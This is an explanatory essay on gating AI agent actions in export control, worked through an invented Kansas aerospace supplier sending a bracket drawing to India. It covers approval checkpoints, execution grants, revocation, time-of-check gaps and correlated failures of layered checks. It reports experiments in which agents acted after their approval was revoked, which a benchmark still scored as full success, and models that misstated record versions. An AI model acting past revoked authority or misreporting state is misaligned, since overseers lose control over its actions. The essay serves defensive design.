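Some checks can cause the harm they are meant to prevent. To classify a new drawing, someone has to open it. If that person is a foreign national without authorization, or if the company sends the drawing to a model on a foreign server, the check itself may be an unlicensed export. The company therefore has to establish who may see the drawing before asking anyone to classify it. Identity checks should also come early because a refusal can reveal information. An intruder who receives the message "this file needs a license for India" learns that the file is controlled.

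The savings in the formula come from refusing requests early. Approving everything that passes the $0.01 screen without review would save far more, cutting the cost to one cent, but it would also let through every harmful request that only the reviewer would have stopped. A cheap check should therefore be able to refuse a request on its own, but not approve one if the law or the risk tier requires another check.

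*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a structure that helps with this. An action needs permission under both a "root policy" and an "operational policy", and the operational policy can add to the root policy's restrictions but never remove any. An exporter could put its legal duties in the root policy and its own, stricter rules in the operational one. A manager who wanted faster approvals could then relax the company's rules without accidentally removing a license check.

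### A drawing for a subcontractor

In this invented example, an aerospace supplier in Kansas has an agent that handles messages to subcontractors. At 5 p.m. on Monday, a purchasing manager named Ana asks it to send a bracket drawing to a machine shop in India. The agent proposes a tool call that includes the file, the recipient's address and the purpose.

| Step | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
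| Identity | Are Ana's sign-in and the agent's credential valid? | Yes |
| Delegation | May Ana send this drawing, and does her grant to the agent cover it? | Yes, until 6 p.m. |
| Classification | How has the company classified this exact file? | Controlled technology |
| Recipient screening | Do the shop, its owners or its managers match a government list? | No |
| License | Does this transfer need a license, and does the company have one that fits? | Yes to both; the license covers civil aircraft parts until June 30 |
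| Risk tier | How serious and reversible is the action? | Top tier, so a person must approve it |
| Approval | Does the export officer accept the transfer? | Yes, at 10 a.m. on Tuesday |
| Execution | Do all these results still hold? | Yes, so the file goes out at 2 p.m. |
| Record | What did the system and the officer decide, and what happened? | Saved at each step |

The system looks up the classification by the file's digest, because two revisions can have the same name. If the company had never classified this revision, an engineer might need an hour to do it, so the system should screen the recipient first, which costs a few cents and requires only the shop's name and ownership. The license check has to wait for both results, because it compares the item, parties, destination and stated use with the terms of the license.

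The officer reviews requests after the automatic checks because her time is expensive and she needs their results. She opens the drawing, reads the shop's statement that the bracket is for a passenger aircraft, and compares it with the license. If she spends 30 minutes on each request and the automatic checks stop 16 of the 200 she would otherwise review each month, they save her eight hours a month.

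### Pausing for approval

The officer has already gone home when Ana makes her request, so the agent has to wait overnight. In *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, a method for specifying and testing company agents, Song (2026) treats human approval as a checkpoint, where the system stops before the action has any effect and saves the state of the run. Song recommends two automatic tests. The first checks that the system stops in time and that the saved checkpoint is valid. The second resumes the run with a simulated approval and a simulated rejection, and checks that the agent handles both correctly.

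The checkpoint for the bracket should include the exact call, the results so far and the reason for the transfer. The reason matters because Ana's grant to the agent expires at 6 p.m. on Monday. Surapani and colleagues point out that when a token expires partway through a task, the system may have to reauthorize the agent without a record of the task's purpose. On Tuesday morning, the authorization server should issue a new token only if Ana still has the necessary rights and still wants the drawing sent.

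Song's two tests do not cover facts that change during the pause. The supplier can add a test that saves a checkpoint, replaces the file, simulates an approval of the old version and confirms that nothing is sent. The method's benefits are also uncertain, because Song reports no controlled experiment. One case study is a small program without a language model, and the other uses invented numbers.

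The agent may change overnight, for instance if its provider replaces the model. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) examines whether an old authorization should remain valid after such a change. The change makes little difference to the bracket, because the officer approves one exact call that the new model cannot alter. It matters more for Ana's broader grant, which the new model could use to propose other transfers. Song treats a forced change of model as a new release that needs its own tests.

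### What must still hold at execution

The officer approves the transfer at 10 a.m., but the supplier's file gateway doesn't send it until 2 p.m. Wu, Zhang and colleagues define what has to remain true at that point. Their design keeps the decision separate from the authority to act on it. An "execution release contract" records the decision, the exact action, the policy versions and the evidence. The system can then issue an "execution grant", which permits that action once. Before the grant takes effect, the system must confirm that:

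- the contract is valid and its decision is "allow";
- the grant belongs to that contract, is no broader than it, and has not been used or revoked;
- the action is identical to the one in the contract;
- the current time is within the contract's validity period;
- both policies are the same versions as before and still permit the action;
- the action still fits the user's authorized intent;
- the evidence and circumstances match those in the contract, and every required piece of evidence is still valid.

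If any condition is false or the system cannot determine it, the action does not run.

The validity period can last only as long as the shortest-lived item it depends on:

end = min(token, screening, approval, license)

Suppose the agent's new token expires at 6 p.m. on Tuesday, the screening result from 5 p.m. on Monday is good for 24 hours, and the officer's approval lasts until Wednesday morning. The supplier then has until 5 p.m. on Tuesday to send the drawing, even though the license runs until June 30.

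Wu, Zhang and colleagues also require the system to check these conditions, use up the grant and carry out the action in one indivisible step. An experiment in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) shows why. The researchers had agents send proposed changes to a database, then altered the relevant records just before the write, after any separate check had run. A separate check was no better than no check, with unsafe results in 45.5% of decisions in both cases. Several kinds of check built into the write itself each allowed no unsafe results in 3,520 decisions. The 45.5% is not a rate for ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately altered the records at that moment.

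Measures that leave the gap open may help less. The review *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a combination of rewritten prompts, monitoring and merged tools that reduced the share of agents' runs with such flaws from 12% to 8%.

A supplier cannot fully combine checking another company and sending it a file into one indivisible step. The supplier can lock its own records while it sends the drawing, but it cannot stop the government from listing the shop one second after the check, so it can only keep the time between the check and the transfer short.

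The evidence for the full design is limited. Wu, Zhang and colleagues, who work for a security company, built a small program for payments. It gave the specified result in all 34 decision tests and all 15 tests of how grants and contracts change over time. When 32 requests tried to use the same grant at once, exactly one succeeded in each of 100 trials. These results show that a program can follow the rules, but not that it would be secure in a real company. The design also assumes that every action must pass through the checks (complete mediation), so it offers no protection if the agent can email the drawing without going through them.

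### Three changes after approval

#### The file changes

At 11 a.m. on Tuesday, an engineer saves revision D of the bracket under the same file name. The last check fails because the file's digest does not match the one the officer approved, so the gateway sends nothing. The change might have added controlled technology, so the supplier has to classify revision D and then repeat the license check and the approval. If the gateway kept a copy of revision C, it could lawfully send that. But the shop would then make an outdated part, so the agent should ask Ana which revision she wants.

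#### The recipient is newly listed

At noon, the government adds the machine shop to a list of restricted parties. Monday's screening result is unchanged and still within its 24-hour limit, so if the last check looks only at that result, the drawing goes out. The supplier therefore needs to include the list's current version among the facts the last check compares.

A strict version check would also block the transfer if the government had added only an unrelated company. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, a check on the version of the relevant record blocked 80% of the harmless changes. A check on the conditions for the action blocked none of them, but it missed all five additional hazards that those conditions did not cover.

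The supplier can combine the two approaches. When the list changes, the system screens the shop again. If there is still no match, it makes a new decision using the officer's existing approval. In this case it finds a match, so it holds the drawing and anything else waiting to go to the shop. The officer must then determine whether the existing license still covers the transfer.

The version number has to come from the system's own records. When Zheng and colleagues relied on the number the agent supplied, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe changes, because some models wrote a different number from the one they had received. When the software kept the number itself, there were no unsafe changes.

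#### A military end use comes to light

At 1 p.m., the shop emails a salesperson and mentions that the bracket is for a military drone. The file, recipient, list and license text haven't changed, so the last check can pass even though the license covers only civil aircraft parts.

The supplier can prevent this only if the salesperson's information reaches the system. A simple method is to let any employee place a hold on a recipient, which blocks every pending transfer until the officer removes the hold. Software can also flag incoming messages that mention military customers. In the design by Wu, Zhang and colleagues, the new information would put the evidence of civil use in a "conflict" state, and the system would refuse the transfer. The officer would then have to decide whether to cancel it or seek a new license.

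### Expiry and revocation

An approval can expire without anyone acting, but revoking it works only if the revocation reaches the enforcement point in time. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) tested withdrawing an approval just before an agent made its first change. Without a check at that point, four models made unauthorized changes in all 12 of their runs, and the benchmark still gave them full credit for the task. The same models made no unauthorized changes when a status query returned a notice of the revocation. A check at the moment of the change blocked every revoked action by design. The sample is small, but it suggests that even a cooperative agent cannot be relied on to stop if it isn't told about the revocation.

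Giving the authority a version number can make revocation take effect sooner. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), each authorization includes the version number that was current when the system issued it. Withdrawing an approval can raise the current number, and the enforcement point then rejects any authorization with the old one, even one that is waiting in a queue or that the agent has passed to another agent.

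Zhou and Zhang note that the effect of revoking an approval depends on how far the operation has progressed. If the drawing is still in the queue, the supplier can cancel the transfer. If the connection times out after the gateway has started sending the drawing, the supplier may not know whether it arrived, and should treat it as possibly delivered and check before trying again. After delivery, withdrawing the approval can only prevent further transfers.

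The supplier can keep control for longer by sending a link to a server in the United States instead of an attachment. The system can then repeat the checks when the shop tries to download the drawing, and block the download if the government has listed the shop in the meantime.

If the officer's approval lasted only ten minutes, it would expire before the gateway sent the file, and she would have to approve the same drawing again. Surapani and colleagues warn that asking for renewed approval too often causes fatigue, while asking too rarely leaves outdated authority in place. A reasonable compromise is to repeat the automatic checks every time and return to the officer only if a fact she relied on has changed.

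As with the budgets in Sigdel and Baral's algorithm, two agents could both use the last unit of a shared limit, such as the last of 100 brackets that a license lets the supplier ship. Zhou and Zhang solve this by checking the remaining quantity and reserving it in a single step.

### When a check is unavailable

If the screening service is down, the system has no evidence either way about whether the shop is on a list. Song distinguishes four outcomes of a lookup: a value, no match, a failure and outdated information. Finding no match counts in the shop's favor only if the source is complete enough. A screening service that has not loaded today's list could find no match for a company that the government added this morning.

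Song illustrates the danger with a program that assigns 600 kW of electrical demand to two sites. One site has 400 kW available, and the record for the other is missing. A common programming shortcut treats the missing record as zero and reports a shortage of 200 kW. The corrected version reports insufficient evidence. In export screening, the equivalent mistake is to treat a failed search as "no match", which would allow the drawing to be sent.

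The system should hold the transfer and retry the lookup later. Wu, Zhang and colleagues similarly allow an action only when every required piece of evidence is "valid", and refuse it when any piece is unknown, missing, expired or conflicting.

This policy makes outages more disruptive. If the process depends on five services that each work 99.5% of the time, and their failures are independent, all five are available about 97.5% of the time. A supplier with 500 requests a month would have to hold about 12 of them. The supplier can reduce the delays with a backup service, or with a local copy of the government's list that it updates several times a day.

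### The record

The record should let an investigator work out why the drawing was or was not sent. It should include the exact call, the file's digest, the policy and list versions, each result and its time, and the officer's name and reasons. Song also links each run to the versions of the model, prompts and tools the company was using, so that someone can reproduce the conditions later.

An approval does not prove that the approved action took place. The supplier should therefore make one entry before the gateway sends the drawing and another after the gateway receives the result. If the system crashes in between, staff can see from the unmatched first entry that the drawing may have been sent.

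A second program can recalculate the decision from the record. Wu, Zhang and colleagues built one and found that it and their original program gave different reasons why a request with an empty target should fail. They fixed this by making both programs follow the same definition. Because the two programs shared some code and came from the same team, they could share mistakes.

If the record contains the drawing and an auditor abroad can open it, the supplier may export the technology a second time. The supplier can avoid this by storing the digest in the record and keeping the drawing in a restricted archive.

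### Do layers multiply safety?

A common argument for using several checks is that their miss rates multiply. If three independent checks each miss 10% of harmful requests, together they miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that 5% of harmful requests rest on a false statement that all three checks accept. If s is that share, m is each check's miss rate for the other requests and n is the number of checks, the total share that passes is:

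s + (1 − s)mⁿ = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 5.1%

This is about 50 times the first estimate. Adding a fourth check that accepts the same statement would lower the total only to about 5.0%. A different kind of check that caught 80% of the remaining harmful requests, including those with the false statement, would lower it to about 1%.

The supplier's process has this weakness because the license check compares the shop's stated use with the license, the officer reads the same statement, and the last check confirms that the statement has not changed. A false statement can pass all three. The officer could get separate evidence by phoning the aircraft manufacturer that supposedly ordered the bracket, using a number that did not come from the shop.

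Testing each check separately would not reveal the problem. In the example, each check misses the 5% of harmful requests with the false statement and a tenth of the rest, or 14.5% in total. Multiplying the three 14.5% rates gives 0.3%, still far below the true 5.1%. The supplier has to run all the checks on the same test requests and count how many requests get past all of them.

The 5% is an assumption, but Anthropic's August experiment offers some evidence that human and classifier mistakes overlap. The paid testers refused 137 of the 937 dangerous commands that the classifier blocked (14.6%), but only six of the 116 that it missed (5.2%). If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have refused about 16 of those 116. Some dangerous commands probably look harmless to both people and models.

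Even with the shared weakness, using three checks instead of one reduces the share of harmful requests that pass from 14.5% to 5.1%. But once most of the remaining failures share a cause, the supplier gains more from a new source of evidence than from another check of the same kind.

### Emergencies

Holding a request can also cause harm. The earlier formula for when a review is worth its cost can include the cost of the delay:

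p × L × d > c + h × D

The left side is still the average loss that the review prevents, and c is the cost of the review. The new terms are h, the delay in hours, and D, the cost of each hour of delay.

Suppose an aircraft is grounded until the machine shop can make the bracket, at a cost of $5,000 an hour. If the request has a 0.1% chance of causing a $10 million loss, and the officer would detect 80% of harmful requests, her review prevents an average loss of $8,000. Waiting 17 hours for her to return would cost $85,000. If an officer on call could review the request within an hour, the delay would cost at most $5,000 and the review perhaps $30, so on-call review is better here than either waiting until morning or skipping the review.

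Another answer is emergency access, which lets an authorized person run an action with fewer checks and requires someone else to review the decision afterward. It works well for a hospital agent that opens an unconscious patient's record for a doctor who does not normally have access. The patient could die if the doctor had to wait, and if the doctor had no good reason to see the record, the hospital can discipline them and prevent further access.

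It works less well for the drawing, because a later review cannot bring the file back. It also cannot waive legal requirements. Only the supplier's own rules require the officer's approval, so the supplier could let a trained deputy approve urgent transfers. But if the license has expired, someone still has to find another legal basis for the export, even if the aircraft is grounded.

Emergency access also gives attackers a reason to claim urgency, as the false CFO did in Uppala's test. The supplier can limit emergency access to named people who sign in with a hardware key, and to one action at a time. The system should notify a second person immediately, record the reason and set a deadline for the review. The reviews should count how many uses were real emergencies. If only three of 60 uses in a month were urgent, the ordinary process is probably too slow, or staff are using emergency access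 to avoid it.
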